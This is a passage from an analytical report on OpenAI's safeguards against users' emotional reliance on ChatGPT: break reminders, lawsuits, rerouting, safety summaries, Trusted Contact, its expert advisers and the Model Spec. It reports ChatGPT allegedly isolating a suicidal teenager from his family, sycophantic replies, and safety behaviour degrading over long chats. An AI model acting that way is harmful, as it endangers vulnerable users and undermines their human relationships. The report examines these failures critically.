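The same result could therefore come from a weak reminder or a very effective one. OpenAI could estimate the effect more precisely with data it should already have, by comparing how many conversations end between minutes 85 and 90 with how many end between minutes 90 and 95. A sharp jump when the reminder appears would be good evidence that it has an effect. A randomized trial would provide better evidence. If OpenAI is reluctant to withhold a safety feature from teenagers, it could randomly assign some to see the reminder at 75 minutes and others at 105, then compare the two groups between those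 times.

The outcome is also unclear, because the press reports do not give the minimum length of a break. A teenager who spends six minutes working through an algebra problem on paper may look the same in the data as one who has gone out to see friends. If ending a chat includes starting a new one, some of the successes may be teenagers who never left ChatGPT. Because the figure counts conversations rather than people, those who have many long sessions affect it most. Even a large effect on the next five minutes would not show whether anyone used ChatGPT less that week or felt less dependent on it. One measure of success in the August 2025 post was whether people come back, so a user who leaves at 90 minutes and returns the next day would still count as a success by that measure.

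### Evidence from other products

ChatGPT's break reminders are on by default, which avoids the low uptake Instagram saw when it launched an optional tool called Take a Break in December 2021. Only 0.18% of Instagram's teenage users turned it on in the first half of 2022, according to testimony from George Volichenko, a former data scientist at its parent company, Meta, which Novaknown described in *Instagram’s Teen ‘Break’ Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026). He testified in a case that 29 American states had brought against Meta. The feature is now on by default for teenagers, as Schenck (2026) noted in *Apps may keep giving us tools to break our addiction to them*. The 0.18% figure doesn't show whether the tool reduced use among the teenagers who turned it on.

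The wording of a reminder may also matter. A study at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill found that mental health warnings on social media can reduce teenagers' screen time, and that blunt warnings about depression and anxiety worked best, according to KPRC AM 950's *Mental Health Warnings Put A Brake On Teens Scrolling* (2026). ChatGPT's reminder, by contrast, mentions no risk and gives no reason to stop. The finding may not apply to people in the middle of a conversation rather than scrolling through a feed, and a frightening message could be cruel to someone who is using ChatGPT because she is already depressed. Still, the finding is a reason for OpenAI to test firmer wording.

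OpenAI or an independent group could test break reminders by showing different wordings to different people and measuring how long they stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) reports a similar experiment on messages meant to keep people from leaving. Participants, who were paid $3 each, talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot replied either neutrally or with one of several such messages, such as a plea not to leave. A short paid session would not reproduce the pull of a months-long habit, but it could at least show whether one wording works better than another.

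### Whether long sessions are a sign of reliance

The main evidence for using time as a sign of emotional reliance comes from a trial in which Fang and colleagues found a link between longer daily use and emotional dependence. But they didn't measure the length of single sessions, and most participants used the chatbot too briefly to provide much evidence about 90-minute sessions. Someone who opens ChatGPT for four minutes whenever she feels anxious may use it a lot without ever having a long session.

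Long sessions can also be ordinary work. The Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δημοσιοποιεί στοιχεία χρήσης του ChatGPT από εφήβους εν μέσω ανησυχιών* (2026) reports that over 80% of teenagers with sessions of more than three hours had made at least one request related to learning. This is weak evidence, because a teenager who asked one question about photosynthesis and spent the rest of the time talking about a breakup would count. Phang and colleagues provide better evidence, having found that emotional signs were rare among most of the heavy voice users they studied.

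Because reliance is rare, a timer will mostly reach people who don't have the problem. Suppose 100 of 100,000 users are emotionally reliant, and half of those 100 have long sessions, compared with 2% of everyone else. The reminder would appear to 50 reliant users and 1,998 others, so about one recipient in 40 would be reliant. It would miss the other 50 reliant users. Dismissing an unneeded reminder takes only one click, so this is no argument against having reminders. But OpenAI can't use the number of people who see them to estimate how many are reliant, and anything more forceful than a pop-up would need a better trigger.

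A person's own failed attempts to cut down may be a more useful sign than the length of a session. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* found that in one of its two groups, participants' sense of failing to reduce their time on AI rose by about 18% over the study (p = 0.040). The other group showed no such increase, and because the study used several measures of dependence, one result at that level could be due to chance. But asking about failed attempts, unlike timing a session, distinguishes people who are absorbed in something from people who want to stop and can't. A reminder may well help people who want to stop, provided that they find it harder to dismiss than their own earlier decision to stop.

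## Lawsuits over long conversations and the real-time safeguards that followed

Three weeks after OpenAI introduced break reminders, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide drew attention to long conversations. The company then began announcing safeguards that respond to what users write.

### The Raine complaint and OpenAI's answer

On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine of California sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who died by suicide that April. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The parents' *Complaint* (2025) claims that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers, and that the company was negligent.

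Much of the case concerns Adam's attachment to ChatGPT. He began using it for homework in September 2024 and soon confided in it, according to the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact. In March he wrote that it was his only friend, except perhaps his brother, who knew only what Adam showed him. ChatGPT replied that his brother had met only that version of him, while it had seen everything and was "still your friend". Adam later wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT advised against this and proposed making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". The complaint alleges that ChatGPT was "actively displacing his real-life relationships" (quoted in Duffy, 2025, *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*).

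These messages, taken from chat transcripts and court records, come close to OpenAI's description of emotional reliance. Adam said he wanted someone to stop him, and the model steered him away from the people who could have. His parents allege that ChatGPT caused his isolation and death, which OpenAI denies.

PolitiFact reported that OpenAI, in its answer to the lawsuit, said Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. OpenAI attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. It also invoked Section 230, the US law that shields online services from liability for what others post, according to a news report that techyes reposted.

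The hundred referrals are relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care, but they don't refute the claim about attachment. A model can recommend a hotline in one message and present itself as the only one who understands in the next. OpenAI has a better argument on causation in the boy's earlier risk factors, since he might have sought out long conversations because he was already in distress. Outsiders cannot weigh these claims well because each side selected its own evidence, with the parents choosing excerpts and OpenAI a count. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that it had given the court the transcripts under seal, and added in December that the family wanted to keep only a select portion sealed.

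### From seven suits to more than thirty

In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more suits in California. Four concerned people who had died by suicide: Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joseph Ceccanti (48). Their ages appear in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The other three plaintiffs, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, sued over harm to themselves.

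The lawyers asked for all seven cases to be handled together with the Raine case. In their motion, which accompanies San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), they make a shared allegation that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency through a memory full of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, sycophancy, a push to keep conversations going, and constant availability. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), Shamblin's family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to isolate himself, and that the isolation led to dependency and severe depression. PolitiFact reported that he and the chatbot had come to say "I love you".

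Several of these features also make ChatGPT useful. Memory spares people from repeating themselves, and constant availability helps someone who has a question at three in the morning. The plaintiffs will therefore have to show that OpenAI could have built a safer version, or that it knew of a danger and failed to warn people. The March 2025 studies may help them show that OpenAI knew of a danger, because the studies linked heavy use to dependence, although they did not establish cause.

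On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination for twelve cases and paused them until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported the request, and the Raines had opposed it. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman was in charge and had approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Four more private suits followed in San Francisco on 14 October, the day eight states sued separately (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December the coordinated proceeding contained 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Focal News is a small local site, so the exact number is uncertain.

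The total number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how many people became attached to ChatGPT. The estate of a woman killed by her delusional son filed one of the original twelve. A later suit concerns a woman with epilepsy who died after ChatGPT allegedly helped her stop her medication, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. The total excludes 37 suits over a mass shooting in Canada, which mainly concern OpenAI's failure to alert the police, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

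The known rulings are procedural, and none decides whether ChatGPT caused a death. In April 2026, a federal judge allowed the estate of a man who had killed his mother to sue in federal court while her estate sued in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Courts have also not settled whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI denied that it is in October, in suits over a shooting in Florida, according to Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the California court agreed with OpenAI, the defective design claims could fail regardless of what the transcripts contain, though ordinary negligence claims might survive.

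The suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, is unusual because it probably involves a model newer than GPT-4o, which had left the app in February 2026. His family alleges that on 30 March he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them in the 23 days before he died, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI offered alerts to parents by then, but only for linked accounts, and LBCI does not mention whether the family had one. The family describes three months of philosophical conversations that allegedly convinced him that life was suffering, but no pattern of excessive use. If that is accurate, a safeguard designed to detect attachment or very long sessions could have missed him.

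### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), in which it admitted that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges. It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but might give an answer that violates its own rules after many messages. The only reason OpenAI offered was that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation gets longer.

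Chatting with a model leaves its trained weights unchanged, but each reply depends on both its training and everything in the conversation so far. At the first message, there is almost no earlier text to influence the reply. After several hundred messages, the text contains several hundred examples of a warm confidant who goes along with the user, and a language model tends to continue a text in the same manner. Safety training has probably also used mostly short conversations, which take less work to write and grade, so the model has had less training in breaking an established pattern. In very long chats, an early warning sign may fall outside the text the model can still process. These explanations are plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed them.

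Long conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards never weakened, because they give the model more chances to fail. If each reply to a person in crisis had a 0.1% chance of being harmful (an invented figure), the chance of at least one harmful reply in *n* replies would be 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 1% for ten replies, 10% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. Any weakening would add to this risk. Tests with single prompts could detect the 0.1% risk but not the weakening. In February 2026, six months after the admission, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced new tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

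The company has also added three safeguards that act while people are using ChatGPT:

| | Rerouting | Safety summaries | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 2 September 2025 | 14 May 2026 | 7 May 2026 |
| Input | The current conversation | Warning signs from earlier conversations | Conversations of adults who enroll |
| Decision | A router looks for signs such as acute distress | A safety model writes a note for later use | Software flags a risk, then people review it |
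| Output | A reasoning model answers | ChatGPT answers more cautiously | A short message to a friend or relative |
| Stated scope | Some sensitive conversations | Self-harm and harm to others | Self-harm |

### Rerouting to another model

ChatGPT already had a router that chose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI said it would soon use the router to send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model such as GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had selected. It said reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in its tests. OpenAI's October 2025 post on sensitive conversations lists this rerouting among the changes already made.

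Rerouting helps only if the router detects the problem. OpenAI had admitted in August that the classifiers it used to block harmful content sometimes rated messages as less serious than they were, and a router could make the same mistake when someone calmly describes a suicide plan. It could also wrongly flag a novelist who is writing about a suicidal character. OpenAI did not publish how often either error happens. Even when the router works, the new model has to continue the same conversation, including whatever the previous model said.

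Many of GPT-4o's users were angry that ChatGPT overrode their choice of model. Their objection concerns safety as well as customer service. A woman who writes about her father's death may feel rebuffed if the reply comes in an unfamiliar, more guarded voice. If she learns to hide her grief to keep the model she likes, the router has fewer signs of distress to detect. But someone in acute distress can't easily judge which model is safest. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer undesirable responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, which is a reason to switch models, though a 25% reduction would still leave three-quarters of those responses.

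OpenAI did not name emotional reliance as a trigger for rerouting, and the one example it gave was acute distress. Adam's message about his only friend might not have triggered the switch. OpenAI says GPT-5 is also better at avoiding unhealthy reliance, so a rerouted user may benefit, but only if something else in the conversation triggers the switch.

### Summaries of earlier warning signs

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety summaries, which are short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. They help ChatGPT connect separate conversations, for example when someone mentions suicidal thoughts on Monday and asks a question on Thursday that looks harmless on its own. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and can then calm the situation, withhold details or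 suggest something safer. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited but unspecified time. The post also describes new training to help the model recognize signs that build up within one conversation.

OpenAI tested these changes on difficult simulated conversations and reported how much its measure of safe responses improved:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
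| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, but its figures imply an upper limit. If safe responses became 50% more common, they made up at most two-thirds of responses before the update, because a 50% increase from two-thirds reaches 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the limit is one-half. Either way, the model failed at least a third of the long self-harm tests before the update. OpenAI chose these cases because they were hard, so the failure rate in real conversations was presumably much lower. But the company had admitted the weakness more than eight months earlier, and its tests suggest that much of it remained.

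The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in over 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score matters because a false note could make ChatGPT treat a user as suicidal days after a misunderstanding, and an average does not show how many notes contained a serious error. OpenAI found no meaningful difference in users' preferences in ordinary chats, which suggests few side effects for most people but is little evidence about the effect on the few with a wrong note.

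In the post, OpenAI limits this work to self-harm and harm to others. It says it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity, but does not mention emotional reliance. The method would be technically well suited to reliance, which develops over weeks and rarely shows in a single message. But tracking it would mean keeping notes on people's loneliness and friendships, for many more users and probably for longer than the current work does. That is a fair reason to hesitate, though OpenAI has not given any reason for leaving reliance out.

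### Trusted Contact

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name one other adult for OpenAI to notify in a suspected crisis. The contact has a week to accept the invitation. If automated monitoring later detects a possible serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then examines the case, ideally within an hour. If they agree that the risk may be serious, the contact gets an email, text message or in-app notification with the general reason for the alert and a request to check in, but no details or transcript of the chat.

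The warning gives users a chance to reach out first, and leaving out the transcript protects their privacy. But a user who doesn't want anyone to know may stop writing or switch accounts after the warning, and a friend who learns only that self-harm came up may not realize how urgent the situation is.

Human review should reduce false alarms, but reviewers can also dismiss real ones. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) excerpts a suit in which a woman alleges that OpenAI's software shut down the account of a man who was stalking her, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. The allegation is unproven, and the case concerned danger to others and predates Trusted Contact.

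The bigger limitation is that people have to enroll. When OpenAI previewed the feature, Futurism pointed out that some users confide in ChatGPT because they don't want to tell another person. They are unlikely to sign up, and Instagram's experience with its optional break tool suggests that few others will. Futurism also asked whether signs of mania or delusion would trigger an alert, but as launched, the feature covers only self-harm.

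Emotional reliance alone, even when severe, therefore triggers no message. It may also make Trusted Contact harder to use, because someone who has replaced friends and family with ChatGPT may have nobody to nominate. The feature would work best for such a person if they enrolled while they still had a friend to ask.

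## The expert council and the clinicians OpenAI consulted

OpenAI developed Trusted Contact with advice from two groups of outside experts. The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is a small panel that comments on policy and feature design. The Global Physician Network is a pool of a few hundred clinicians who write ideal answers, draw up grading criteria and rate ChatGPT's responses, so their work affects the model more directly than the council's does.

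### Eight advisers with a broad mandate

OpenAI announced the council on 14 October 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued. The lawsuit probably wasn't what started it, because OpenAI wrote a week after the suit that it had begun convening the experts earlier that year. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* put the original membership at eight:

| Member | Affiliation | Field |
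|---|---|---|
| David Bickham | Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard Medical School | Social media and young people's mental health |
| Mathilde Cerioli | everyone.AI, a nonprofit | AI and children's cognitive and emotional development |
| Munmun De Choudhury | Georgia Tech | Computing, online technology and mental health |
| Tracy Dennis-Tiwary | Hunter College, Arcade Therapeutics | Psychology and digital games for mental health |
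| Sara Johansen | Stanford University | Psychiatry and digital mental health |
| David Mohr | Northwestern University | Technology to prevent and treat depression and anxiety |
| Andrew Przybylski | University of Oxford | Effects of games and social media on well-being |
| Robert K. Ross | Formerly head of The California Endowment | Pediatrics, public health and health philanthropy |

Most of the council's members study how technology affects people, and several specialize in young people. Their expertise suits the problem of emotional reliance fairly well, since attachment to a chatbot has a lot to do with habit, motivation and product design, but it suits the problem of suicide less well.

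OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' job as advising the company, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. The mandate covers Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as well as ChatGPT. The September post had been a little more specific, and mentioned measuring well-being, setting priorities and designing future safeguards.

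OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance depends on where healthy engagement ends, so a council that helps define "healthy" could strongly influence what counts as emotional reliance. OpenAI published the definition two weeks after announcing the council. It credited unnamed outside mental health and safety experts with reviewing its definitions and did not mention the council, though some council members may have been among those experts.

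It is also unclear how often the council meets. Members held their first session in person the week before the announcement and met the teams they would advise. OpenAI promised "regular check-ins" and "recurring meetings" but gave no interval. If the council meets only twice a year, rather than every month, it will mostly hear about decisions that staff have already made instead of following features from first design to launch.

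### How a clinician's judgment reaches the model

The network is older than the council and has a wider purpose. By September 2025, OpenAI had worked with the network's physicians for about a year on projects such as HealthBench, an open test of how well models handle health conversations. Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a pediatrician, leads the network, according to OpenAI Academy's *How Dr. Rebecca Soskin Hicks is helping patients navigate care between visits* (2026).

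In September 2025 OpenAI counted more than 250 physicians in the network, of whom more than 90 had contributed to research on mental health. By late October it counted nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, of whom more than 170 had supported its recent mental health research, which it used in the October update to GPT-5. Each of those 170 did at least one of the following: write ideal responses to prompts about mental health, analyze the model's responses, rate the safety of responses from different models, or give general guidance. The total doesn't show how much work each person did.

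Later counts are harder to reconcile. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 26 specialties. In August, OpenAI wrote that it worked with more than 260 "mental health experts". Either these are two different groups of about the same size, or one of OpenAI's descriptions is imprecise.

An ideal response gives the model an example to imitate in supervised fine-tuning, while a rubric, which is a list of criteria with points attached, lets OpenAI grade answers that no clinician has read. The company's clearest public example of using rubrics is MentalHealthBench, a set of 1,215 synthetic conversations that it released in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop it. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud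 mental* reports that two experts independently wrote criteria for each conversation, a third reviewed them, and each criterion carried a value between −10 and 10, depending on its clinical importance.

If a man writes that he no longer needs his friends because ChatGPT understands him, a hypothetical rubric might give a reply 6 points for asking what has happened with those friends, 4 for acknowledging that he feels understood, and −9 for agreeing that nobody else understands him. A reply that acknowledges his feeling but agrees that nobody else does would score −5, while one that acknowledges the feeling and asks about his friends would score 10. The negative value matters because without it the flattering reply would still earn 4 points.

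OpenAI then had each model write four answers to every conversation, or 4,860 in all, and used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its own models, to check them against the criteria. This lets a few dozen experts influence far more answers than they could read, but it also means that a model, rather than the experts, judges the answers. Diario TI cautioned that the results are not independent clinical validation, because OpenAI designed the test, chose the grader and published the scores.

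The experts often disagree. When clinicians judged whether GPT-5 and GPT-4o responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable, they agreed 71–77% of the time, but some agreement happens by chance. If two experts each approved half of the answers at random, they would agree 50% of the time, and 74% agreement would be about halfway from there to perfect agreement. If each approved 80% at random, they would agree 68% of the time, and 74% would be less than a fifth of the way from there to perfect agreement. OpenAI called the reliability "fair", which seems about right.

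Because clinicians disagree, the claim that they approved an answer is weaker than it sounds. For roughly a quarter of the answers, a different clinician would have given a different verdict, and someone at OpenAI has to decide which view goes into the taxonomy. The disagreement is no reason to leave clinicians out, since OpenAI's engineers would presumably agree even less about what to write to a person in crisis.

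A benchmark's results also depend on which conversations it includes. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), an analysis in *BMJ Mental Health*, identified 332 mental health conversations among the 5,000 in HealthBench. Of those 332, about 89 (26.8%) concerned postpartum depression, 15 (4.5%) suicidal crisis and 3 (0.9%) psychosis. A model could fail all three psychosis conversations with little effect on its overall score, however carefully physicians had written the criteria. OpenAI has since built more targeted tests with the network, but in October 2025 it described them as internal, so outsiders can't do the same count for those tests.

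By June 2026 physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 sample responses, though this number covers health in general, from lab results to insurance. The October 2025 review of serious mental health situations covered just over 1,800. OpenAI also reported in June that a panel of physicians had preferred GPT-5.5 Instant's health answers to those other physicians had written without AI. That comparison did not single out conversations about loneliness and attachment. If physicians come to prefer a model's answers there too, new models will learn less from the ideal responses clinicians write, and clinicians will contribute more by spotting what is wrong with an answer.

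### What the advisers can change

Neither group can overrule the company. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it "remains accountable for the choices we make", and said much the same when it introduced the council's members. This is sensible in one respect, because it stops OpenAI from blaming a bad decision on its advisers. But the announcement gives the council no right to see internal data, delay a launch or publish a dissent. It also doesn't describe the council as independent, though that word would prove little without terms that protected the council's independence. OpenAI did use the word in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* for a group it set up in September 2026.

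The best-documented effect of the advice is on parental controls. OpenAI asked individual council members which controls to build first and how to notify parents when a teenager seems to be in distress, and wrote that their feedback had shaped the tone of those notifications. *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, also reported this contribution. Tone matters because an alarming message may lead a parent to confront the teenager, who may then stop confiding in anyone. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September, before the council's first formal session, so the credit belongs to people it had consulted informally rather than to the council as a body.

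OpenAI named both groups as collaborators on Trusted Contact but did not specify what either had changed. A company can consult experts and then do what it intended to do anyway, so outsiders could judge the council's influence only if they knew what it had recommended and what OpenAI had planned beforehand. Open disagreements, most obviously the council's objection to erotic chat, are more informative.

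OpenAI promised to share "what comes out of this work", which could mean anything from full recommendations to a sentence in a blog post. It did not commit to publishing the council's advice or explaining why it rejected any of it. OpenAI also did not say in the announcement whether members are paid. Payment would not discredit them, since unpaid advisers may have little time to give, but readers would want to know about it. The Jed Foundation, a charity that works to prevent suicide among young people, pointed out in its *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* that pharmaceutical companies have to report their payments to physicians. It wants AI companies to undergo independent audits, with funding disclosures and checks for conflicts of interest.

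The council members' names and employers are public, but only part of the physician network is. *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that many of the physicians who advised on ChatGPT Health, a later product for medical questions, had also worked on the HealthBench test, and that OpenAI's May 2025 report on the test names its contributors. OpenAI did not name the more than 170 clinicians who contributed to its mental health work in its October 2025 post.

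The clinicians have more influence than the council over individual sentences, but possibly less over everything else. They can decide that a reply about a user's only friend deserves −9 points. OpenAI decides how many such conversations to include in training, how much weight to give the score relative to user approval, and how low a score must be to stop a launch. Better rubrics would have turned the testers' doubts about the April 2025 update into a score that was harder to dismiss, but someone would still have had to act on it.

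### The missing suicide specialist

The council quickly drew criticism because none of its eight members specialized in suicide prevention, according to ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025), which relayed an article in Ars Technica. A month earlier, more than forty experts had called for people with experience in that field to be involved. The omission stood out because the council was formed soon after the Raine suit.

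OpenAI answered that it also works with others, including the Global Physician Network and policymakers. This answer has some merit, because the network's mental health members include psychiatrists and crisis intervention workers, who are better placed than a professor of computing to judge a reply to someone planning suicide. The nonprofit Partnership on AI also held a two-day workshop at OpenAI's office on how chatbots should handle suicide and self-harm, which it describes in *When a Chatbot Becomes Your Therapist*.

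But this answer doesn't fully meet the objection. Clinicians who rate replies work on questions OpenAI has already chosen, while the council was supposed to help set priorities and design safeguards. A suicide specialist on the council might have asked for something that no rating exercise would produce. For example, the Jed Foundation proposes that a chatbot contact a young person again 24 to 72 hours after a crisis, modeled on follow-up messages that research has shown to reduce suicide attempts. The council would have been a good place to debate this product decision, because a chatbot that writes first to ask how someone is feeling may also deepen that person's emotional reliance on it.

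### Two names fewer

A later version of OpenAI's page about the council lists six members, without Johansen and Przybylski, and gives no date or reason for the change. Of the six, only Ross is a physician, and he trained as a pediatrician.

Johansen seems to have joined OpenAI. *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI*, which OpenAI published in August 2026, identifies a Dr. Sara Johansen as the company's head of mental health and well-being product policy. The post does not mention the council, but the name and field make it very likely that she is the same person. She probably has more influence now than she had as an adviser, since she works on product policy every day. The move is less good for the council's independence, because if advising OpenAI can lead to a senior job there, members have some reason to be agreeable, even if none of them ever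 acts on it.

The American Psychological Association is in a different position, because it has its own staff, members and reputation, and OpenAI cannot choose its leaders. In August 2026, the two organizations were still planning to produce guidance for parents, and resources to help clinicians and school psychologists recognize overreliance on AI and intervene. These could help address a part of the problem that OpenAI's classifiers can't detect, because a school psychologist can ask a teenager and his parents whether he still sees his friends.

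## What the Model Spec tells the model about users' relationships

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public statement of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented a first draft in May 2024, and by February 2025 the document had grown to 63 pages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*. OpenAI did not add a section on users' relationships until October 2025.

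### Which instructions win

Every rule in OpenAI's Model Spec and every instruction the model receives has a level of authority. When two conflict, the model should follow the higher one. The version of 12 February 2025 had four levels for rules: platform, developer, user and guideline. The version dated 11 April, 13 days before the sycophantic update, kept them. In September OpenAI renamed the top level "root" and placed it above its own system messages, which had previously had the same rank.

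| Level | Who can override a rule at this level | Example from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Respect real-world ties |
| System | OpenAI, through system messages | Limits on erotica |
| Developer | Also companies that build on OpenAI's models | No definitive legal or medical advice |
| User | Also users, if they ask explicitly | Don't be sycophantic |
| Guideline | Also users, through context alone | Express uncertainty |

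The rule on relationships is therefore stricter than the rule on flattery. ChatGPT can give a user nothing but praise, within limits, if the user explicitly asks for it. But while the relationship rule is in force, no user, developer or OpenAI system prompt can authorize ChatGPT to take the place of a user's friends.

### How a rule reaches the model

A written rule has no effect until OpenAI trains a model to follow it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the Model Spec is mainly for human readers and that no single method teaches everything in it. OpenAI's October 2025 post outlines the process for sensitive conversations. Staff define the kinds of harm, begin to measure them, ask outside experts to review the definitions, train the model and measure again. They also write taxonomies, which are detailed guides to good and bad replies.

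One rule is that ChatGPT may not undermine a user's friendships. Someone has to describe what undermining looks like in a conversation before clinicians can write ideal replies and rubrics for it. Some of the rule's meaning may get lost at each step. For example, a model could learn to suggest talking to friends in every reply without learning to notice when a user has none.

OpenAI says the behavior described in the Model Spec is usually zero to three months ahead of what its models do. But the retrained GPT-5 began reaching users on 3 October 2025, and the new rules weren't published until 27 October, so the published section can't have guided that training. It probably condensed internal policies that staff were already using. OpenAI describes much of the writing as "translation" of existing work.

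OpenAI also gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training may lag behind the text, may accidentally teach the opposite of a rule, can't cover every situation, and may produce good answers for reasons that fail in new situations. The April update is a clear case of accidentally teaching the opposite of a rule, since OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when it trained the sycophantic model.

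Tests are therefore at least as important as the wording. Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced Model Spec Evals, a set of tests that covers as many of the document's statements as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI reports that successive models have improved broadly, though it attributes a small part of the improvement to judging older models by newer rules. Such a broad test can show that a model ignores a rule altogether, but it is a poor way to measure how the model treats someone who has talked to it every night for three months.

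### What changed between versions

| Version | Main changes relevant to relationships |
|---|---|
| 12 February 2025 | Critical feedback is among the stated aims |
| 11 April 2025 | The levels of authority stay the same |
| 12 September 2025 | Root becomes the top level, and a section called "No other objectives" appears |
| 27 October 2025 | A new section covers real-world ties, and the self-harm section also covers delusions and mania |
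| 18 December 2025 | New principles cover users under 18 |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI clarifies relational principles for teenagers and the handling of false premises |

In its summaries of the December and August updates, OpenAI mentions no change to the October section on adults' relationships. The August clarification about false or unsupported premises could affect conversations about delusions, but OpenAI doesn't connect it to mental health in the summary.

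The rule against sycophancy is the oldest of the relevant rules. In OpenAI's Model Spec of 27 October 2025, the assistant's job is to be useful to people rather than to "flatter them or agree with them all the time." Its factual answers should not change because a user has revealed an opinion, and on creative work it should be "a firm sounding board" rather than "a sponge that doles out praise." OpenAI had this aim before the April failure. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company's post accompanying the February version, promised critical feedback when appropriate, and The Decoder's headline that month mentioned a less sycophantic ChatGPT. OpenAI's summaries of the later updates list no change to this rule. That seems reasonable, because the April failure came from training and testing, and stricter wording would probably not have prevented it.

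The section "Respect real-world ties" was new. It says the assistant should "support the user’s connection to the wider world," even if the user sees the assistant as a companion. The assistant may not enter a relationship that "undermines the user’s capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions and interpersonal relationships." It should help people make their own decisions, and it "may not proactively escalate emotional closeness through initiating undue emotional familiarity or proactive flirtation."

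In one of the four examples that accompany these sentences, a user reports romantic feelings for the assistant and asks whether that is okay. The good reply is warm and says the feelings are fine if they don't harm real relationships or cause the user to withdraw. The bad reply claims a special connection and tells the user not to worry about other people, because "I see you like they never could." The bad reply closely resembles what ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine about his brother, though OpenAI has not said that his case inspired the example.

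The other addition extended a section that was titled "Do not encourage self-harm" in February, according to the headings listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The October heading adds "delusions, or mania". The assistant should affirm what a user feels "without affirming or escalating any ungrounded belief" that might lead to distress, and try to "recognize potential signs of delusions or mania and respond safely and empathetically."

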